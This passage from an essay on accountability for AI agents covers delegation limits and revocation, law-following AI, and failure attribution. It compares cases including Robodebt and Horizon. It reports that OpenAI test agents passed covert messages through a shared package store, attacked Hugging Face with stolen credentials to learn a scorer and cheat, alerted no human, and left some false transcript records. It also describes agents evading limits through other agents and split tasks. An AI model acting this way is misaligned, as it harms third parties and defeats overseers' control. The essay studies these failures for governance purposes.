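The agent also needs authority with clear limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "delegation token", a digital record that a person signs to authorise a particular agent. It can record what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the person has withdrawn it. A bank or website would check the token before letting the agent act. The design extends the technology that already lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings from an airline.

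South and colleagues want the firmest limits to be on what an agent can access. If the director tells an agent in plain English not to cut off anyone vulnerable, the agent has to decide who is vulnerable. If she instead gives it no access to the payment system, the agent has nothing to interpret, and the limit holds even if somebody tricks it. A language model could translate plain instructions into access rules for a person to approve. But South and colleagues concede that people may miss errors in the translation, or approve everything without reading it if requests come too often.

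An agent should never pass on more authority than it received. It could also get around its own limits by asking another agent to act for it. A drafting agent that cannot end payments might ask the payments agent to end one, and the payments agent might assume that somebody had authorised the request. Reid and colleagues call this a "confused deputy" failure. They recommend narrowing the authority at each handover and checking it again before every sensitive action.

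Human organisations also separate duties, so that nobody can both start and approve an important transaction. The agency can apply the same rule to agents, though this helps only if the approver doesn't repeat the first agent's mistakes.

The records should be kept where the agents cannot alter them. When several organisations are involved, Reid and colleagues suggest that each should sign a record of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared log that reveals tampering. A signature commits the organisation to the record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

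When somebody revokes an agent's authority, the revocation must also reach every sub-agent below it. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, unseen, after someone has shut down the agent that launched them. They recommend that a shutdown pass automatically down the chain and that every agent also have a time limit, in case the shutdown signal doesn't reach it.

### A payment of $50,000

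Suppose the benefits agency receives a $50,000 invoice from its contractor. On Monday, the agency's finance officer authorises a payments agent to deal with the week's bills, and the payments agent creates an invoice agent to handle this one.

| Holder | What the holder may do | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance officer | Pay approved suppliers and delegate that power | $200,000 | End of the year |
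| Payments agent | Pay approved suppliers | $60,000 | Friday, 5 p.m. |
| Invoice agent | Prepare one payment to the contractor | $50,000 | Wednesday, 5 p.m. |

Any payment above $10,000 also needs the approval of an official outside the finance department.

On Tuesday morning, the invoice agent finds that the amount matches the contract. The invoice gives a new bank account, so the agent prepares a payment to it. The payment system rejects it because the new account is not on the list of approved accounts, which neither agent can change. The refusal goes into the log. The invoice agent tries again with the contractor's usual account, the outside official approves, and the system schedules the payment for 3 p.m.

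At 2 p.m., the finance officer notices the refusal in the log and phones the contractor, who says the invoice is a forgery. The officer revokes the payments agent's authority, and the invoice agent loses its authority too, because that authority came from the payments agent. At 3 p.m., the payment system checks the authority again, finds it is no longer valid and does not release the money.

The official's review would not have stopped the payment, because he saw a plausible amount going to a familiar account. The agency kept its money because the system recorded the refusal, waited before paying and checked the authority again.

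Reid and colleagues give an example in which nobody makes the second check. A company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the manager realises she meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company has to use the marketplace's dispute process because it cannot cancel a deal with another organisation on its own.

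Some payments can be reversed, and Chan and colleagues propose making it easier to undo agents' actions. But they note that this could make developers and users less careful, and that some harm cannot be undone. If an agent wrongly stops a claimant's benefits and she loses her home, restoring the payments doesn't give her the home back.

### Where the comparison with human organisations fails

The finance officer could stop the payment because the agency controlled both agents as well as the payment system and the list of accounts. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, in which one organisation governs every agent. In federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as they might in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar parties, and no common authority governs them all.

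The agency's dealings with its contractor would be federated if a contract set rules for both sides' agents. The finance officer could not switch off the contractor's agents, but the contract could require the contractor to do so, or let the agency cut their connection to its systems.

In open environments, even identifying an agent may be impossible. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Technical standards for identifying agents exist, but no widely trusted body issues the identities. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free security certificates automatically, and nobody has built an equivalent for agents.

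Even inside one organisation, the comparison with human staff goes only so far. Reid and colleagues think that limited permissions, separate duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers carry over from human organisations fairly well. They list four differences that require new methods:

- Agents act so quickly that a failure can spread before anyone can intervene.
- Many agents can be copies of one design, so a single flaw can affect all of them at once.
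- An agent's identity may be short-lived, and the threat of dismissal or legal liability does not deter it.
- Agents may come to communicate in ways that people cannot read.

These differences qualify the claim that agents are easier to control than officials. Cancelling an agent's access in a second is of little use if the harm takes half a second, which is why the delay until 3 p.m. mattered. The agency can limit 2,000 drafting agents more precisely than 2,000 clerks, but if it sets one limit wrongly, all 2,000 may make the same mistake. And since the agents don't fear dismissal, the limits have to prevent some of the harm that a clerk's caution prevents now.

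Reid and colleagues also leave out two topics that are important for hybrid structures. They focus on how agents interact with one another and don't cover workplaces where people and agents delegate to each other as peers, which they leave for future work. They don't examine failures in which the people in charge break the agreed rules.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Suppose the finance officer wants to steal the $50,000. She adds her brother's company to the approved list, tells the payments agent that the company did some consulting, and persuades a friend in another department to approve the payment. The system makes the payment because every permission is valid.

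Law-following AI is meant to help in cases like this one, because it concerns what agents do with the access they have. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to obey human laws. They expect agents to become able to do almost anything an expert can do with a computer, including committing crimes. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that a government should not entrust agents with its powers until it has verified that they will obey the law even when told not to.

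A law normally imposes duties on persons, and an agent is not a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies the central innovation of the law-following AI proposal as "legal actorship", under which an agent would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Unlike an electronic person, such an agent would not necessarily shield its owner from a victim's claims. Its duties would not depend on punishment, because the developer would have to build the agent to comply.

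The agent still has to recognise a crime. A payments agent that sees only an invoice and two valid approvals has little reason to suspect the finance officer. If it also sees that her brother owns the company and that nobody can produce any consulting work, it might refuse or ask questions. So the agent would need more information to judge whether an order is lawful, but the designers of delegated authority want it to have as little access as possible. A separate agent that can see the ownership records but has no power to pay could ease this conflict.

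Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's work on coups, proposes that AI systems follow the law and their company's rules, and report suspicious activity to several stakeholders. The payments agent might report the finance officer to the agency's auditor, its board and a regulator. If it reported only to her superior, the officer would need to win over just one person.

Stakeholders could receive too many such reports to read. In the earlier example, the agency's 2,000 drafting agents produce 60,000 drafts a day. If they wrongly reported one in a thousand, each stakeholder would receive 60 false alarms a day. The agency could ask for reports only about serious matters, but somebody would have to decide which matters are serious.

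Legal scholars have not settled how this should work. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step that leaves many important questions open. More than forty scholars, mainly from law and computer science, discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the discussion without reporting a consensus.

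### A registry of trusted agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted a bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would create a federal registry of trusted agents. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would keep the registry so that people don't give personal data to dangerous agents. The draft would give agents rights and responsibilities when they use large online platforms. It would also require an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts or credit cards to act in that person's interest, in a "fiduciary-like manner", much as a trustee must.

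Warner released the text in 2026 as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill in Congress, so it has no legal force.

The duty would protect the person who uses an agent, such as someone who asks one to book a flight. It would do less for the benefits claimant, because the drafting agent works for the agency. She might gain indirectly if the registry made it easier to find out who is responsible for an agent, or if she used a trusted agent of her own to prepare an appeal.

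### Whoever holds the keys holds the power

The finance officer's power to revoke an agent's authority is useful when it lets her stop a forged invoice, but she could also use it to switch off an agent that was about to report her to the auditor. A human auditor she tried to remove might appeal or tell a newspaper. The ease of revoking agents, the main attraction of this view, therefore also makes it easier for one person to remove a check on herself.

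The same problem arises on a larger scale with whoever issues identities or runs a registry. An issuer that can cancel an agent's identity can decide who may use agents at all. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company could refuse to recognise its rivals' identifiers. South and colleagues add that companies such as Google, which confirm people's identities when they log in to other services, could track what each person's agents do across the internet.

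Certification also doesn't guarantee honest checking. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Designers can respond by giving the keys to different people. In the agency, the auditor could hold the only key to the reporting agent, and restarting a stopped agent could require two people. South and colleagues discuss identity credentials that a person can present without going through one central provider each time. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work.

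But dividing control of identities makes revocation harder. Reid and colleagues point out that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check an agent's credential, no one can reliably announce that the credential is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems use credentials that expire quickly. If a credential lasts an hour, an agent can keep using it for at most an hour after its owner decides to stop it. But the 2,000 drafting agents, running around the clock, would then need 48,000 renewals a day, and whoever grants the renewals could stop the agents by refusing.

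So designers have to choose between faster revocation and less central control, at least with current methods. They may also find it hard to change the design later. Chan and colleagues compare this problem with the system that directs traffic between internet networks, which lets any network claim to know a route. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. A safer version of the system exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

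### People can change the laws that should bind them

Law-following agents protect people only as well as the law does. A government with a large enough majority could legalise ending payments to its opponents, and agents that would previously have refused the order would then carry it out. In March 1933, the Enabling Act allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Agents that treated legality as sufficient would carry out any legal order, however monstrous. Human officials can still refuse such orders, although most German officials did not.

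Part of the reply is that law-following need not mean obeying whatever the government enacted most recently. The discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post on the idea, clarifies that agents would follow some defined set of human rules, which need not include every law. A developer could therefore give constitutional rights priority over new decrees, or have agents pause when a decree removes a court's power to review them. Obeying the law could also be a minimum, so an agent that refuses illegal orders may refuse some legal ones too.

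These replies give more power to whoever defines the set and decides what else an agent may refuse. If that is an AI company, its employees could block a law that an elected parliament passed properly. If it is the government, the original problem returns. Having courts decide disputed cases seems better than either, but a government that controls the courts could get around that too. Agents that follow the law would still make it harder to seize power quickly, because a leader would first have to change the law in public, which would give people some time to oppose him.

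### Permitted acts can add up to a forbidden one

The agency requires a second approval for payments above $10,000. A dishonest officer could have agents make five payments of exactly $10,000 and move the whole $50,000 without that approval. Agents can also exceed a limit together even if none passes on more authority than it received. The payments agent, which has a $60,000 limit, could create three invoice agents with limits of $50,000 each. None would have more authority than the payments agent, but together they could spend $150,000.

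With money, the solution is fairly simple. All the agents can draw on one shared balance, and the approval rule can apply to the total that each supplier receives in a month. If the officer spreads the payments over five companies, the system also has to know that her brother owns all five. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent could similarly divide a harmful task among sub-agents. Identifiers that lead back to the first agent would help investigators connect the subtasks.

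Other harms are harder to count. One agent may look up a claimant's address, another her medical appointments and a third her bank transactions, each for a permitted reason. Anyone who combines the results can follow her life in detail, which the law might forbid. An agent that follows the law but sees only one of these requests has no reason to refuse it.

The loop in which the contractor lowers its threshold and the clerks approve faster has the same structure. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, because the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Better records can't identify a culprit in such cases, so Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who will answer for the whole system, and monitoring the agents together as well as separately.

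Within the agency, the director could set a limit on how many payments agents may end in a week and have the system stop when they reach it. She would not need to know which step was at fault. To do the same across several organisations, somebody would need access to all their records and the authority to stop all their agents. According to Reid and colleagues, no one has that access or authority in open environments.

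## Can anyone reconstruct how a decision was made?

Even when one organisation holds all the records and controls all the agents, someone has to work out what happened. The five views differ on how often this is possible, and their remedies depend on it to different degrees.

To punish someone fairly, a forum has to know what that person did and could have foreseen. To hold a whole organisation liable, it may need to know only that the harm came from that organisation, as in Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada. Revoking access requires even less information. The finance officer who stopped the $50,000 payment knew that the invoice was forged, but not who had forged it. Informed refusal requires less detail than a trial, but the information has to arrive sooner, because a clerk can refuse to approve a wrongful termination only if she recognises it before she approves it.

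### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they could all reach the same store of software packages, and they learned to leave messages there.

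Two accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
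|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages in the shared store |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the messages and the ExploitGym run behind them, but the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the store; OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control, rebuilds the store and resumes testing |
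| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which eventually locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

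Tracing the attack to OpenAI took nine days from its start and depended partly on luck. The alert on 19 July concerned other activity, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

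### What the agents were after

The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that checked how the agents got their answers.

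OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had reported the same in July. The two accounts overlap. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Of the same 100, 25 had been assigned to the work by another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An AI model sorted the agents into these categories, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the results carefully. They add that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

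Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One called it malicious and did not take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it complied.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. They regarded reporting as outside their task or saw no easy way to do it, and some raised the alarm on the message board instead. This is discouraging for proposals that rely on agents to report wrongdoing, since the agents often recognised it. However, the tests ran without many of OpenAI's usual safeguards, and OpenAI says that using its products' instructions and software can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise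 infrastructure in such tests.

### Who decided to attack?

On 9 July, the agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. A second agent found some the next day and posted them. Early on 11 July, the second agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents left their work to join in. That afternoon, a third agent gained deeper control and began assigning work. The main organiser of the board's earlier projects played only a small part.

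So no agent ordered the attack, and the second agent needed no one's approval to begin it. The board had some rules that let agents claim a task, call for a pause or veto a plan, but in one case an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead. The board had no procedure for deciding as a whole whether to attack, so it was more like Critch's group walking to a restaurant than a panel with a voting rule.

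The human decisions are easier to identify. On 27 June, somebody advised that the run didn't need to stop, and on 7 July somebody approved restarting the experiments. Researchers also gave some agents budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

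The question "Who decided to attack Hugging Face?" therefore has no good answer, but "Who decided to keep the agents running?" probably does. The second question is more useful to a forum because the people it concerns can explain themselves. Yet neither report explains why the on-call team gave its advice, although Wijk and colleagues quote individual agents' reasoning as they broke in.

### How the investigators worked

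Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

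What the investigators could find depended heavily on which records OpenAI gave them. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. They asked for more, and on the third visit OpenAI brought the total to about 1,300. They learned only then that about 7% of the transcripts contained some false records of what an agent had done. The false entries they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

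To check how complete the larger set was, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent for another six. This is impressive for records of agents that were trying to deceive a scorer, and it counts against the claim that such systems are opaque in principle.

But nobody could read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The reviewing agent didn't make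 clear that this was deceptive, and a second reviewer suggested that the first had been too harsh.

Wijk and colleagues saw no specific lies but say they might have missed some. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

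### How well AI can find the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested this kind of analysis on smaller cases. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest error that caused the task to fail. A model has to find both from the log.

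The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. In a log with five equally active agents and 50 steps, random guessing would name the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 2% of the time.

Naming the agent that failed is easier than finding the step where it failed, partly because each agent acts many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The agent's name may be enough for the benefits agency's director to suspend the drafting agent. Before blaming anyone, she would also need to know whether the agent had misread a claimant's file or relied on a bad flag from the contractor.

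Methods have improved since. In June 2026, *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reported a small, specialised system that finds the decisive step more accurately than methods based on large language models, and in 79% less time than the fastest of them. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claimed the best step accuracy yet on both parts of Who&When, by modelling how an error spreads through later steps. But all the methods it compared were still much less accurate at identifying the decisive step than at identifying the responsible agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more forgiving measure, how often a method comes within a fixed number of steps of the right one. That may be good enough for an investigator who will read that part of the log anyway.

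*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether a failure has a single correct explanation. It compares several answers from a model with the judgements of several people, and finds that models do well by this standard, though the test is also easier because more answers count as right. Allowing several explanations seems a better way to describe the loop between the contractor and the clerks, where lowering the threshold and approving drafts too fast both contribute.

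The Hugging Face investigation was harder than any of these tests in at least two ways. It covered many more agents, and some of the records were false. The benchmark logs also begin after someone has set the task, so they can't show whether the mistake was setting that task in the first place.

### The contracts that DOGE's tool selected

In the second case, the software was easier to examine than the people. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer working at the Department of Veterans Affairs, wrote a program that used a language model to read the agency's contracts and label as "munchable" those the agency could do without.

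ProPublica obtained the code and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Experts ProPublica consulted thought the program was badly unsuited to the task.

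The department says that people made the decisions. When it announced in early March 2025 that it was cancelling 585 contracts, it said that the career staff responsible for each contract, senior leaders and contracting officials had reviewed them, and that the contracts were duplicative or not essential to its mission. Lavingia arrived later that month, so his program can't have selected those contracts. He acknowledged that the program made mistakes and said that he would never advise anyone simply to do what it recommended. He also wrote that DOGE had no direct authority. Agency heads, he said, made the real decisions and let DOGE take the blame for unpopular ones, which would make DOGE itself an accountability sink if he is right.

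The program's list and the department's cancellations overlap, but this does not show that one caused the other. Two dozen out of more than 2,000 is about 1%, which could mean that officials rejected most of the recommendations or that they had barely begun to act on them. To find out, someone would need the reviewers' notes on the contracts they kept as well as those they cancelled.

It was just as hard to establish who ran DOGE. In February 2025, a White House official told a court that Elon Musk was only an adviser to the president, with no formal authority to make government decisions. Then a government lawyer could not tell another judge who DOGE's administrator was. The next day, the White House named Amy Gleason as acting administrator. A week later, Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

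Judge Theodore Chuang ruled in March that Musk had probably exercised powers that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers when DOGE helped dismantle the US Agency for International Development. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later, partly because it appeared from the record that authorised officials had approved or ratified the decisions. Chuang had looked at who appeared to be directing events, while the appeals court looked for an official with the authority to approve the decisions.

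In a separate case, a watchdog group sought DOGE's internal records. A lower court ordered DOGE to disclose the content of its recommendations and whether agencies had followed them, which is the information needed to tell an adviser from a decision-maker. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held that this part of the order went too far.

### Who pays, and who has to agree

Outsiders learned a lot about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them in and covered the main computing costs. A benefits claimant, or a tribunal hearing hundreds of appeals a week, could not spend $400,000 to find out why the agency stopped one payment. The agency could make the reason much cheaper to find by recording the flag and threshold behind each decision at the time.

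Better monitoring may also help people refuse in time. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they did not check this claim. Even if the claim is true, the warning would have gone to OpenAI's staff, and Hugging Face would have depended on them to act on it.

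Needing permission from whoever holds the records is a more serious obstacle than cost. OpenAI chose to cooperate, but it could have ended the inquiry after the first visit, when the investigators had seen less than a third of the relevant activity and did not yet know that some records were false. The government fought disclosure in the DOGE case and partly won. To judge the people involved in the Hugging Face attack, a forum would need the power to demand the agents' transcripts, the on-call team's messages from 27 June and the reasons for the restart on 7 July.

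## Do consequences reach anyone who could have acted otherwise?

A forum can have every record it needs and still do nothing to the people whose decisions caused the harm. Suppose a tribunal finds that the benefits agency wrongly stopped a claimant's payments. The agency might compensate the claimant, pay a penalty, dismiss the director, or stop acting on the contractor's flags. People call all four outcomes accountability, but each can happen without the others. The director loses nothing if the agency compensates the claimant out of its budget, and a dismissed director's successor may keep the same threshold.

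Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments of benefits, is the best-documented older case of harm caused by officials and software together. The Royal Commission that investigated it could compel witnesses and recommend criminal charges, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*. The Hugging Face attack had no forum of this kind.

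### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls as they earn more. The tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. Robodebt's software divided the year's earnings by the number of fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. If they did not, the department could treat the average as their real income and demand money back.

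Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits for 13 fortnights. Her average over 26 fortnights is A$1,000. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the average implies that she received A$450 too much each time. The software gives her a debt of A$5,850. She owes nothing, because she had no earnings while she was claiming. (The benefit rules here are simplified.)

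The method works only for people with steady wages, which many people on benefits don't have. It involved no AI, and a clerk could have done the calculation by hand. *Fearful and forceless* (Jones) reports a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

### Five years of warnings

Two departments shared responsibility. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and proposed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services oversaw the legislation. In late 2014, staff at Social Services advised that averaging was unlawful unless parliament changed the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 said that no change was necessary.

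Front-line staff objected once the scheme was running. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal would have risked a binding ruling. Human Services did not appeal, and went on averaging other people's incomes. This was an especially effective accountability sink, because a complaint could succeed without changing the rule. In 2018, an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft. The government conceded the point in the Federal Court in November 2019.

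Five years before the scheme ended, officials had information showing that the debts were wrong, and nobody needed to reconstruct a machine's reasoning to know it.

### What happened to the victims and the officials

The government agreed in 2020 to settle a class action for about A$1.8 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. Compensation came to A$112 million, an average of less than A$300 per person. TRT World reports that Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in parliament for the distress but did not admit legal liability.

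The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. She also found that Morrison, social services minister in 2015, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The commission's evidence about what officials had known helped the victims reopen their case, which led the government to agree in September 2025 to pay them another A$475 million. The officials themselves did not pay this compensation.

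In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could sanction only those who were still public servants.

Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed part of her report. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Morrison. The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying in a statement published in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could neither compensate victims nor impose a sanction. It reversed that decision after an inspector criticised how its commissioner had handled a conflict of interest.

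On 11 March 2026, NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of Social Services while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The NACC made no corruption finding against Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

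Nobody will face charges as a result. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that prosecutors could not use key admissions that the two made during the investigation, and that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. So a forum that can force people to explain themselves may make it harder to punish them. The government took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. She called the outcome "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

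Both findings concern people who misled other officials. The NACC had to decide whether the six were corrupt, which is a narrower question than who should have stopped the scheme. An official could have run Robodebt for years without asking whether it was lawful and still not be found corrupt.

Similar practices continued after the averaging stopped. In November 2026, the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, warned that the government could repeat the scandal. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report on the warning, describes a tool that sets how much home care older Australians receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and assessors are not allowed to correct its results. The assessors resemble the clerk in the benefits agency but lack even a formal veto. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament,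 introduced a bill in September that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain the decisions and allow a review. The lower house is still considering it.

### Horizon and the Dutch benefits affair

Britain and the Netherlands have had comparable scandals. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the British Post Office, showed false shortfalls in the accounts of local branches. The Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran the branches cover the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It selected some of them with a risk model that used nationality, and often demanded a full year's benefit back over a small mistake.

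| Outcome | Robodebt | Horizon | Dutch benefits affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims compensated | Refunds, cancelled debts and A$587 million in two settlements | More than £1 billion by mid-2025, often many years late | At least €30,000 for each parent recognised as a victim |
| Organisation pays | The state | Mainly the state; Fujitsu had contributed nothing by late 2025 | The state; a regulator also fined the tax authority €2.75 million |
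| Individual sanctioned | Conduct findings against 12 officials, corruption findings against two, no prosecutions | The former chief executive lost an honour; police had charged nobody by late 2025 | The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte led the next one too; prosecutors opened no criminal case |
| Practice stops | Averaging ended in 2019; other tools raise similar concerns | The Post Office stopped the prosecutions but still used Horizon in 2025 | The tax authority dropped the model, and judges ended the all-or-nothing repayments |

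In all three cases, the state paid most of the bill. A large payout normally deters a company because its owners lose money and can replace its managers. Officials who run a public scheme don't lose money when it pays compensation, and the victims contribute to the payout through their taxes.

Horizon also shows that courts can hold the wrong people responsible. They convicted more than 900 subpostmasters in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, helped by a legal presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Parliament had to quash most of the convictions by statute in 2024. The subpostmasters were in a moral crumple zone, since some went to prison for errors in software they could not inspect.

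### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a portal holding statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the model was looking for answers during an OpenAI evaluation, and the breach exposed no personal health records. OpenAI learned of it in August while reviewing incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address.

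Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October after Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said staff had wanted to understand the facts before telling those affected by the breach. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it.

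The committee got an explanation, but it is unclear whether anyone will be sanctioned. The government has set up a taskforce and is considering whether the breach was illegal. No personal records were involved, so there may be few individual victims to compensate. OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day on its own review of past incidents, but the coverage of the hearing mentions no penalty for the company or any employee.

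OpenAI's practices have changed most. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper contact with the internet. OpenAI told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. This response was much faster than the five years it took to end Robodebt, though the evidence for it is largely Kwon's account of his own company.

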